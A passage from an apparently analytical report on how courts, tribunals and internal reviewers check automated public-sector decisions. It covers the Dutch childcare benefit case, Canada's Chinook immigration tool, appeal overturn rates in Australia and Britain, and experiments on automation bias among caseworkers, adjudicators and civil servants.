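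Parents received childcare benefit in advance and later had to show that they had paid for the care, including their own share of the cost. The tax authority, which ran the scheme, began checking systematically only after 2009. If a parent could not account for part of the money, the authority demanded the whole benefit back. The statute did not say what should happen in such a case, and from 2011 the court accepted the authority's reading, which became known as the all-or-nothing line.

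This reading looked sensible in the first cases. Some parents could not account for any of the money, and in one case the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Some were victims of dishonest childminding agencies that had used the parents' login details to claim benefit in their names. In later cases the gaps were smaller but the consequences were the same. In one well-known example, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

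One of the two rulings of 23 October 2019 in which the court changed its position concerned parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for €2,174 in 2014 and €8,016 in 2015. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have owed the full €31,874. If they had to repay only the part they couldn't account for, they would owe about €10,190. The new approach made no difference for parents who could account for nothing.

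The district court in Rotterdam had warned the higher court years earlier. It was already reducing repayments in proportion to the shortfall, and wrote to the higher court to explain why. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court did not change its position and never replied. According to the Raad van State, the higher court had created its own legal problem by reading the statute in a way that left no room for the principle that a decision's effects should be in proportion to its purpose. In 2019 the higher court resolved the problem by reading the same provisions differently, which it could have done earlier.

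The judges also knew little about what happened to parents afterwards. The tax authority's lawyers regularly told them that parents could repay in 24 affordable monthly instalments and that the authority would not collect the rest. But the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when calculating what they could afford, so some still faced forced collection. Disputes about collection went to a different court. The judges settled about 100 cases, which helped those parents, but the court now believes this distracted it from the general problem.

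The Dutch tax authority used software to help choose whom to investigate. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this software to score the risk of incorrect claims. But appeals against repayments were about whether parents could account for the money, so judges had little reason to ask why the program had picked a particular parent. Reviewers who examine only the outcome of an investigation can miss discrimination in how people were chosen for it.

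The 2019 rulings led the finance minister to revise the repayment policy and Parliament to add hardship provisions to the statute. Parents who had lost under the earlier case law could ask the authority to reassess their cases. By 2020 the court was dealing with only nine childcare benefit cases, compared with 209 new ones in 2012.

An earlier victory, in March 2017, had achieved much less. The court ruled that the tax authority had broken the rules when it abruptly stopped paying a group of parents under a fraud investigation. The ruling prompted an internal memo, but the accounting firm PwC later reconstructed the events and concluded that the authority did nothing with the memo. Compensation eventually came through a separate recovery scheme. The advisory division of the Raad van State described the scheme's approach as broad and generous, but questioned whether the government could extend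 it to more groups without further delays.

### An officer's signature in Canada

The Canadian immigration cases are about whether software produced the results, which nobody doubted in Idaho and South Africa. Officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the federal immigration department, use a tool called Chinook, which displays application details in a simpler layout than the department's main database. Refused applicants have argued that Chinook in effect decides their cases.

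The best-known ruling is the Canadian Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied in October 2021 for a permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. An officer refused the application in March 2022 because the officer was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave at the end of his stay or that his business plan offered Canada a significant benefit. Haghshenas argued that the decision was unfair because it was based on artificial intelligence.

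Justice Brown dismissed the case. He found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, although artificial intelligence had "assembled" some of the input. He said the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether the officer had used such a tool, and that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

He was probably right that a person had read this application. The officer noted that the plan predicted profits of more than $540,000 in the first year without naming any clients, and that it budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse to store lift parts, which would be hard to write without looking at the plan. The finding is less useful for judging a refusal with a few standard sentences, which an officer could sign without reading anything.

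The judge also knew little about the tool. The Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* notes that nobody briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government did not rebut the applicant's claims about it. The judge's account differs from the department's own in IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), according to which the tool doesn't use artificial intelligence and has no decision-making algorithms. If so, the refusal was even more clearly the officer's own, but a court can also rule on a tool's role while misunderstanding what the tool does.

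Later applicants have found it hard to go further. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports a 2025 case in which the court dismissed an applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence". *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) describes another applicant for an entrepreneur's permit who failed to persuade the court that officers were refusing such applications en masse. Canadian courts also presume that an officer has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. The applicant therefore has to prove what happened on the officer's screen, usually without knowing anything about it.

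Applicants can still win on other grounds. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a 2024 case about a refused study permit, the Federal Court found nothing unfair about using Chinook but set the refusals aside because they were unreasonable. This supports Justice Brown's view up to a point. If an officer relies on a tool and writes reasons that don't make sense, a court can cancel the refusal without knowing anything about the tool. But if the reasons make sense and overlook a document in the file, the presumption protects the officer.

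Even an applicant who wins in court normally gets a new decision rather than a permit. Canadian judges don't reweigh the evidence, and because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter the country, the standard of fairness for work permit decisions is low. Courts may be stricter about benefits that citizens are entitled to.

### How far a court's order reaches

| Case | What the judges examined | How long it took | What claimants got |
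|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho budgets | The formula and its data | Four years to judgment | Some protection from cuts, and a promise of a new method |
| Arkansas care hours | Whether the state had followed its rule-making procedure | About 16 months to the final ruling | An end to that algorithm |
| South African grant | The checks, the appeal rules and the amount | 18 months to the first ruling, with an appeal still undecided | New rules on paper, suspended during the appeal |
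| Dutch childcare benefit | What the statute required of parents | Eight years before the court changed its line | A right to ask for reassessment, and later compensation |
| *Haghshenas* | The officer's reasons | A year after the refusal | Nothing |

The successful benefit challenges also covered people who had never gone to court, unlike the tribunal wins against Robodebt. The Dutch case shows the risk of rulings that apply so widely. A tribunal member who wrongly accepts an agency's method harms one person. If the highest court makes the same mistake, lower courts find it hard to disagree, and the agency can cite the ruling for years.

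What a court order changes also depends on why the judge issued it. The Idaho judge found fault with the formula itself, so the state had to develop a better one. The Arkansas judge found fault with how the state had adopted its algorithm, and an equally inaccurate one could have survived the lawsuit if the state had announced it properly. Lawyers often prefer the procedural argument because they can prove it without an expert, but their clients may then face another formula a year later.

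None of these courts worked out what an individual should receive. Sometimes the only reason is scale, since no judge could reassess millions of grant applications, but the limits of a judge's role can also be a reason. South African law does allow a court to replace a decision, depending mainly on whether the court is in as good a position as the agency to decide and whether the result is a foregone conclusion. The invented debt of $5,850 might meet that test once the payroll records were in evidence, because the only possible result would then be zero. A care budget would not, because people can reasonably disagree about how much help someone needs.

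### Getting at the software's logic

The Idaho case is the best answer to the common objection that courts can't be relied on because judges can't review what they can't see. The state's claim that its formula was a trade secret did not survive the litigation, and the formula turned out to be much weaker than its precise figures suggested. Lawsuits also exposed the errors over diabetes and cerebral palsy in Arkansas. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that a government must explain why its social policy is reasonable, including the alternatives it considered. Judge Twala relied on this when officials gave him no good explanation for their checks.

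Courts can obtain a tool's logic when they insist, but they sometimes lack the procedure or the inclination. The Idaho and Arkansas plaintiffs could use discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses before trial. But judicial review in Canada usually relies on the record that the official had. When one applicant put five questions about a refusal to the government's lawyer, a Federal Court judge replied that the hearing was not a discovery and that the lawyer had no obligation to answer. Falco (2025), in *Decisions made by AI*, says that requests for the data behind such tools have failed so far, though he expects one to succeed eventually. For now, applicants may know "not much at all" about a tool, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

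Insisting on evidence also works only if the agency has kept it. In an earlier case that CILA discusses, the Chinook spreadsheets were not in the court record because the department had not kept them. An agency has the formula behind a care budget for as long as it uses it, but a record of what an officer saw may be gone the same day. Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, reported that Canadian lawyers have since set up an organisation to monitor the department's tools.

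Some records could help a judge decide whether an official had really looked at a file. Daily Hive quotes an immigration lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, on a refusal whose reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The department replied that artificial intelligence makes no final decisions and that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. The timestamp doesn't disprove this, since an officer could have spent an hour on the file and saved everything at the end. A log of when the officer opened the file and which documents they viewed would be better evidence, and a court could order an agency to produce one if the law required agencies to keep it.

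## What tribunal and internal review records show

Unlike most courts, internal reviewers and tribunals decide what each person should receive, and their records count how often they replace an agency's decision. The records group cases by subject, not by whether software made the decision, so they include many decisions that officials made themselves. They still show what reviewers do when the law lets them substitute a new decision.

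### How often reviewers change decisions

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal finalised 459 social security cases in July 2026 and changed the decision in 24 per cent of them, according to its *ART Caseload Report* (2026). It also finalised 972 cases about the NDIS, the national disability scheme, and 70 per cent ended with a changed decision. For protection visas, which refugees apply for, the share was 8 per cent.

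One month is a short period, and the rates change over time. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2025) put the share at 33 per cent for child support and 43 per cent for migration in the tribunal's first five and a half months. By July 2026 the rates were 26 per cent for child support and 48 per cent for migration. Changes of that size are too small to explain the gap between social security and the NDIS.

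The tribunal counts a decision as changed if it varies, sets aside or remits it, or if the parties agree to replace it. After a remittal, the agency may reach the same result again. An NDIS participant who asked for ten extra supports and settled for one would also count towards the 70 per cent.

The British figures cover only appeals that reached a hearing, whereas the Australian ones include withdrawn and dismissed cases. In January to March 2026, the First-tier Tribunal overturned 67 per cent of the Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions it heard, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). PIP helps people with the extra costs of long-term disability. For Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the rate was 43 per cent.

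In the year to March 2026, the British tribunal closed 101,000 social security appeals. It decided 63 per cent of them at a hearing and found for the claimant in 59 per cent of those, or about 37 per cent of all the appeals it closed. That share would be higher if it included cases the department conceded before a hearing.

Internal reviewers tend to change a smaller share of decisions than tribunals do. At the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the NDIS, internal reviewers closed 11,886 reviews from April to June 2026 and changed 3,047 decisions, or 26 per cent, according to the *NDIS Quarterly Report* (2026).

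| Reviewer | Period | Cases counted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIA internal review | April–June 2026 | All reviews closed | 26% |
| Australian tribunal, NDIS | July 2026 | All cases finalised | 70% |
| Australian tribunal, social security | July 2026 | All cases finalised | 24% |
| UK tribunal, PIP | January–March 2026 | Cases decided at a hearing | 67% |
| UK tribunal, all social security | Year to March 2026 | Cases decided at a hearing | 59% |

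### Same powers, different results

NDIA reviewers change 26 per cent of the NDIS decisions they review, and the tribunal changes 70 per cent. Both can replace a decision, so a difference in legal authority can't explain the gap.

Some of the gap comes from who goes on to the tribunal. About 18 per cent of the NDIA's internal reviews of participants' plans, which set their budgets, lead to a tribunal case. On the June figures, if 1,000 people asked for internal review, reviewers would change about 260 decisions and uphold 740. About 180 people would go on to the tribunal, where 72 per cent of plan decisions change, or about 130. So about half as many decisions change at the tribunal stage as at internal review, although the tribunal rate is much higher.

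Internal reviewers could have changed those 130 decisions but didn't, so they missed about a third of the 390 that eventually changed. This is a rough estimate, because it mixes figures from neighbouring periods and ignores decisions that changed at both stages.

Hearings account for little of the difference in the NDIS. Of the 2,303 tribunal cases closed in April to June 2026, about 67 per cent ended in agreement between the parties. Applicants withdrew 19 per cent, the tribunal dismissed 10 per cent, and 3 per cent, or roughly 70 cases, got a decision after a full hearing. So the NDIA agreed to nearly all the changes, often after its own reviewers had upheld the original decision.

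The British records contain a similar reversal. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calls its internal review "mandatory reconsideration". DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) tracks DWP's reassessments of existing awards between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants appealed after 37 per cent of the completed reconsiderations, and in 45 per cent of those appeals DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the tribunal heard the case. So in about one in six reconsiderations, DWP left in place a decision that it later changed in the claimant's favour without a hearing.

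The official who made the concession had no more power than the one who did the reconsideration. The file may have changed, because some claimants send new medical evidence with the appeal, and sometimes a more experienced official may have looked at it. DWP also now had to concede or defend the decision before an independent tribunal, which gave the official writing the defence a reason to read the file closely. Much of the effect of independent review may therefore come before the tribunal hears the case.

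When a PIP case goes to a hearing, the panel usually includes a doctor as well as a judge, and its members can ask the claimant how they manage on a bad day. In a reconsideration, an official mostly just reads the papers. The statistics record how long people wait, but not how long the panel or the official spends on each case, so nobody can tell from them how much of the difference is due to time per case.

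### New evidence or an old mistake

In its quarterly report, the NDIA attributes changes at internal review mainly to evidence that the first official did not have. It adds that applicants often supply evidence and make new requests while their tribunal cases are under way.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman heard the same account from the NDIA in 2024 and was not satisfied that it was the full explanation. A high rate of settlement could also mean that first decisions were flawed, that internal review was "insufficiently rigorous", or that the NDIA had not told people what information mattered. The NDIA might also have used tribunal cases to explore whether a better decision was possible. The settlement rate is consistent with all of these explanations, which call for different remedies.

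The distinction between new evidence and original error can mislead. In the invented case of the $5,850 debt, the person wins by producing payslips that the agency had never seen. A clerk would probably record that as a change on new evidence, but the agency's mistake was to assume a steady income and never ask for the payslips. The records would be more useful if clerks noted whether the agency could have obtained the evidence earlier and whether anyone asked for it.

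The information people get during an appeal seems to matter a good deal to the outcome. Services Australia told the Ombudsman that Centrelink cases often settle at the tribunal's second stage because its advocates give applicants more detail about the problems with their claims. Applicants also get advice on finding better evidence, and the tribunal often arranges for them to talk to a legal aid lawyer. At the Department of Home Affairs, by contrast, a fair number of people refused citizenship withdraw their cases once an official has explained the refusal properly. The Ombudsman suggested that agencies consider giving everyone that explanation with the first decision.

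Agencies could test these explanations if they recorded why cases settled, but the four that the Ombudsman examined generally did not track this in detail. They mostly measured speed and cost. The NDIA's strategy set targets for resolving 80 per cent of cases within nine months and for cutting legal costs, though it also provided for quarterly reports on themes in its cases. Comcare, which handles injury claims by federal employees, set a target for the share of its tribunal cases with a successful outcome. Its open cases fell from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in June 2023, which was good for people waiting. But an agency can meet a target for successful outcomes by settling the cases it expects to lose, without improving its original decisions.

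Participants in an NDIA trial of independent expert review wanted more chance to discuss their needs during planning and internal review, and some assurance that the reviewer had read all their evidence. Their feedback suggests that people go on to the tribunal partly to be heard. The trial included only people who had already appealed, so it didn't capture the views of those who gave up.

### One change rate, two agencies

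Even a perfect record of causes would cover only the people who asked for review. Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 decisions, and a tribunal changes every wrong decision it reviews and no right ones.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 150 | 150 |
| Right decisions appealed | 100 | 100 |
| Share of appealed decisions changed | 60% | 60% |
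| Wrong decisions left in place | 50 | 2,850 |

The tribunal's statistics for A and B are identical, with 250 appeals and 150 changed decisions each. At A, three out of four people with a wrong decision appeal, perhaps because the letters explain what the agency assumed. At B only one in twenty does, perhaps because people are afraid of losing what they already have. Review therefore corrects 75 per cent of wrong decisions at A and 5 per cent at B.

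Rechecking 200 randomly chosen unappealed files would distinguish A from B, since it would find about one wrong decision at A and about 58 at B.

The same set of cases can also look alarming or trivial depending on which decisions it is measured against. In November 2026 a British peer asked what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal overturns, and Baroness Sherlock, a minister, answered that it was 3 per cent of initial decisions made between April 2021 and March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). That is consistent with tribunals overturning 67 per cent of the decisions they hear, if about one initial decision in 22 reaches a hearing. But neither percentage is an error rate. The 67 per cent covers only claimants who persisted as far as a hearing. Using the 3 per cent as an error rate would mean assuming that every unchallenged decision was right. It also leaves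 out decisions that DWP changed before a hearing and recent ones whose appeals are still in the queue.

Trends are also hard to interpret. In April to June 2024, NDIA reviewers changed 37 per cent of the decisions they looked at, and two years later they changed 26 per cent. The number of changes rose from 2,412 to 3,047, but the number of reviews rose much faster. The rate may have fallen because first decisions improved, reviewers became stricter, or more people with weak cases asked for a review. Over the same period, new tribunal cases rose from 0.71 to 1.30 per cent of active participants, which makes it less likely that people were simply happier with their plans.

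Funding for legal help can also affect the share of decisions changed on appeal. NDIS appeals have more than doubled since 2023–24, according to National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026), and the government has committed $14.7 million over two years to continue extra legal help. Advisers persuade some people not to appeal and help others find the evidence they need to win. Both would raise the share of decisions changed, even if the agency's decisions were no worse.

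The next change may come from the law. The NDIA's *Quarterly Report Q1 2026–27* (2026) describes more than 3,000 simulated assessments for a new way of planning that starts in April 2027. If the new rules bind officials, and so the tribunal, to a calculated budget, the statistics could look better even if the budgets got worse.

### What review costs in time

The Australian tribunal began with about 83,500 cases inherited from its predecessor. By June 2025 it had more than 110,000, and by the end of July 2026 it had 133,745. That month it finalised 7,361 cases, roughly as many as the 7,430 it received. At that rate, clearing the existing cases would take about 18 months even if no new ones arrived.

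Some applicants wait much longer than others. Social security cases take a median of 10 weeks, and the 1,860 still open amount to about four months' work. NDIS cases take a median of 31 weeks, on top of an internal review that the NDIA finishes within its 60-day limit only 48 per cent of the time. There are 54,250 open study visa cases, which would take almost three years to clear at July's pace.

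The Administrative Review Tribunal has few quick ways to speed up. Its *Corporate Plan 2025–26* describes case management systems that are past the end of their life, and funding that already assumes savings from a replacement still being built. The tribunal is also authorising registrars, who are staff and not members, to do some of the work that members used to do, which should leave members more time to decide cases. This is sensible as long as registrars don't judge whether a piece of evidence is worth asking for.

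In Britain the queue of social security appeals is growing faster. In the year to March 2026, tribunals received 45,000 more appeals than they closed, leaving 113,000 open, though a data fault may have inflated that figure by about 5,000. The next edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), which covers April to June, reports 55 per cent more new appeals and 63 per cent more open cases than a year earlier.

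Claimants also wait for internal review before they reach the tribunal. In October 2026, 71,000 PIP reconsiderations and 88,500 for Universal Credit were outstanding, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). An answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* links an increase in decision-makers with a fall in the median time for a PIP reconsideration, from 87 days in October 2025 to 79 days in January 2026. But a reconsideration that upholds a decision can lead to an appeal, and appeals rose in early 2026 just after DWP began to clear more reconsiderations than it received. Faster internal review may have moved part of the queue to the tribunal.

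A claimant who needs both stages can expect to wait about 11 weeks for the reconsideration and then an average of 35 weeks for the appeal. Most of a year without the right benefit will lead some people to give up and others to accept a settlement below what a tribunal would have awarded. The Australian statistics would count such a settlement as a changed decision.

Removing one of the Australian tribunal's two tiers for social security appeals would save time. The Administrative Review Council is conducting an inquiry into these appeals, and in National Legal Aid's submission, *Administrative Review Council* (2025), the legal aid commissions strongly supported keeping both tiers as a less adversarial way to settle disputes and an efficient one for legal services. The settlement rate at the second tier gives them some support. If so many cases settle once people have seen the arguments and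 spoken to a lawyer, the second tier provides something the first lacks. But the same fact could justify giving people the lawyer and the explanation at the first tier, which would be quicker for everyone.

### Deciding without a hearing

In February 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law that lets the tribunal decide more cases without a hearing. The Administrative Review Council (2026) noted in July that the Act requires the tribunal to make certain migration decisions "on the papers", meaning from written material alone. A further bill, intended to help the tribunal and a federal court manage their migration cases, was before Parliament at the time.

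The first argument for the change is the backlog. Study visas make up two-thirds of open migration cases, and the median study visa case takes 70 weeks, so a student may win after the course has finished. Many refusals depend on documents such as an enrolment record or a bank statement, which a member can read without a hearing. Long waits also encourage weak appeals, because people can usually stay in Australia while they wait. Holding a hearing for every student takes time that members could spend on people whose cases depend on being heard.

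The tribunal changes the decision in 48 per cent of the study visa cases it finalises. Because so many refusals are changed on review, making the review less thorough is risky. A hearing lets a member notice what is missing and ask for it. Applicants without a lawyer often don't know which fact will decide their case, and some are writing in a second language. A member who works only from the papers sees what the first official saw, plus whatever the applicant added.

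The papers are enough only if the person knows what to send. Someone who receives the invented $5,850 debt and attaches a year of payslips would win without a hearing, but someone who writes only "I reported everything correctly" needs a tribunal member to ask when the job ended. If the law had required the agency to state in its letter that it had assumed equal pay in every fortnight, most people could have answered that question in writing. Fuller reasons at the start would therefore make decisions on the papers safer, and they are cheaper than hearings.

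The 48 per cent figure doesn't separate changes that came from a document from those that came from something the applicant said, so it can't settle the argument. If the law allowed it, the tribunal could send a random share of eligible cases to a hearing and compare the results with those of cases decided on the papers. A large difference would mean that applicants were losing cases they should have won, while a small one would justify deciding other simple disputes on the papers too.

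## Controlled experiments on automation bias

Experiments with planted errors can show how many wrong decisions reviewers let through, which tribunal records can't. Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence.

### Two errors from the cockpit

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in aircraft cockpits. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without one. The people without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and the accurate instruments in front of them.

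Researchers call the first mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. An aged care assessor makes an error of omission if she sees that a person is declining fast but does not raise it because the software has not marked the case as urgent. An official makes an error of commission if he approves a debt that payslips on the file disprove.

The invented debt of $5,850 is a less clear case of automation bias. An official who has only the annual total has no evidence against the figure, so approving it may reflect a lack of information rather than bias. It is automation bias if the official would have asked for payslips had the computer not already supplied an answer.

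A 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military by Parasuraman and Manzey traced both errors to how people divide their attention. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, people are most likely to skip their own checks when they have many other things to think about.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good automated advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Automation bias lowers a reviewer's hit rate, while algorithm aversion raises the false-alarm rate.

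### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot

The experiment closest to everyday benefits work took place in mid-2025. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps, the US benefit for buying groceries. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct between caseworkers, from 53 to 100 per cent.

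The questions were hard because the researchers based them on errors that state auditors often find. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent right. Those with suggestions averaged 70 per cent, but their accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the suggestion was right. The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
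|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On the easy questions, three in four caseworkers answered correctly without help, but fewer than one in three did after seeing a wrong suggestion. Many of them must therefore have dropped an answer they would have reached on their own.

These figures imply that a chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions only if more than roughly 80 per cent of its suggestions are right. If a share p is right, their accuracy is 85p + 30(1 − p) per cent, compared with 75 per cent unaided. On hard questions, where caseworkers know little, a chatbot that is right about 17 per cent of the time would break even. The 80 per cent threshold is a rough estimate, since it rests on only four easy questions, but it is close to the accuracy of a real product. Nava,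 the company that worked with the researchers, has a chatbot for these caseworkers that got 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76 per cent of a sample that the researchers put in open-ended form.

On the same 35 questions, when the chatbot's suggestion was correct, the caseworkers still gave a different answer 27 per cent of the time. Those whose chatbot was right on at least 96 per cent of questions scored only 76 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

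The caseworkers often overrode the chatbot, but their checking was still close to a rubber stamp because they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with it about as often however good it was.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google, a chatbot or other outside help, so they could check a suggestion only against memory. In an office they could have opened the policy manual. Only 4 per cent said they were very familiar with the material, and 37 per cent failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept those who failed in the main results because caseworkers are busy and distracted at work too, and their accuracy was not significantly different from the others'. The participants advise applicants and do not decide claims, so their mistakes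 would not be official decisions.

### Adjudicators and army cadets

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a trial with eight adjudicators who decide claims at Colorado's unemployment benefits agency. The adjudicators worked on 200 old claims in which a worker had quit. They wrote follow-up questions for the worker or the employer, the step that Robodebt left out. In alternate weeks they had a language model that suggested topics and drafted questions for them to edit. Six quality reviewers and managers at the agency then compared questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

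All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful. It saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. The tool did seem to help two adjudicators who said it often gave them new topics. Their questionnaires were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, and the gap disappeared with it. This is promising for inexperienced staff, though the result comes from only two people.

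The trial planted no errors, so it can't measure automation bias. It is more useful for judging the other experiments. Reviewers also compared what adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial with what the agency had actually sent in the same cases. They preferred the trial version in 56 per cent of 105 comparisons and the original in 26 per cent. The agency may have picked better adjudicators than average, and they had no backlog. They may also have taken more care because they knew someone would judge their work. Magesh and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but each implies that people may review better in a trial than in an ordinary week.

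Training may reduce automation bias too. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

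In the rounds where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 18 and 8 per cent. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. When the advice was right, both groups stuck with their own answer in about 45 per cent of trials.

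Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' education, but their comparison with the public can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and the cadets had also done better in the practice rounds. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of good judgement. But the researchers varied the description independently of the advice, so advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as those described as untested. Trusting a tested system is generally sensible, but here it didn't help the cadets spot wrong advice.

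### Three Dutch experiments on hiring and firing teachers

The main test of automation bias in public administration is a set of three survey experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands (*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants played school board members, a role that ordinary citizens can hold there, and had to decide which of three new teachers on trial contracts to let go.

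For each teacher, participants saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources always disagreed. The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. Participants counted as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

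Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow the algorithm's advice more than the consultants'. They also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes or prior views. To test this, they gave the teacher with the lowest score a typical Dutch surname in some versions and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, in others.

| Share of participants who followed the score | Citizens, February 2020 (605) | Citizens, March 2020 (904) | Civil servants, February 2021 (1,345) |
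|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Dutch name | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Moroccan name | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The rows on names include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in March 2020 and 1,203 in February 2021.

None of the three experiments found automation bias. Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants almost alike, and about four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants. The two citizen samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so a smaller bias could have gone unnoticed.

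In the March 2020 experiment, citizens were more likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name (roughly 47 of 383 people, against 35 of 409 when she did not). The evidence for this is thin, because the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if we count the fact that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted its direction in advance. Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among them, the dismissal rate rose from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent when the teacher had a Moroccan name, while among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the rate rose from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent. This difference between the sources could be chance, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence applies to both. But the data are also consistent with selective adherence hardly affecting how people respond to algorithmic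 advice.

Two American experiments by Green and Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss, provide stronger evidence. Lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and relied more on an algorithm's score when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. This fits their finding that the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants did (6.9 against 8.8 per cent, a gap that could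 be chance). The civil servants may instead have given the answers they thought proper, since a panel linked to the government had invited them. If the scandal is the reason, the effect may fade as people forget it.

These experiments measure whether people defer to an algorithm, not whether they decide correctly, because nobody knows which teacher deserved to lose their job. Someone who believed the scores were 95 per cent accurate might reasonably have followed them. The result shows that people do not automatically defer to an algorithm when contrary evidence is in the same table, and that a name may sway some of them, but it doesn't show that they override the algorithm in the right cases.

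### Warnings, explanations and the order of judgment

Agencies can choose what to tell reviewers about the software. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two messages on people who were shortlisting job applicants with an AI dashboard. People who read that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly than people who got only general information. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and more careful people may simply do both.

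This result matters for government because officials often hear the message that failed, which is that they "remain responsible". That rule doesn't identify where the software might go wrong. A warning that the program assumes steady pay would prompt an official to check the job's dates.

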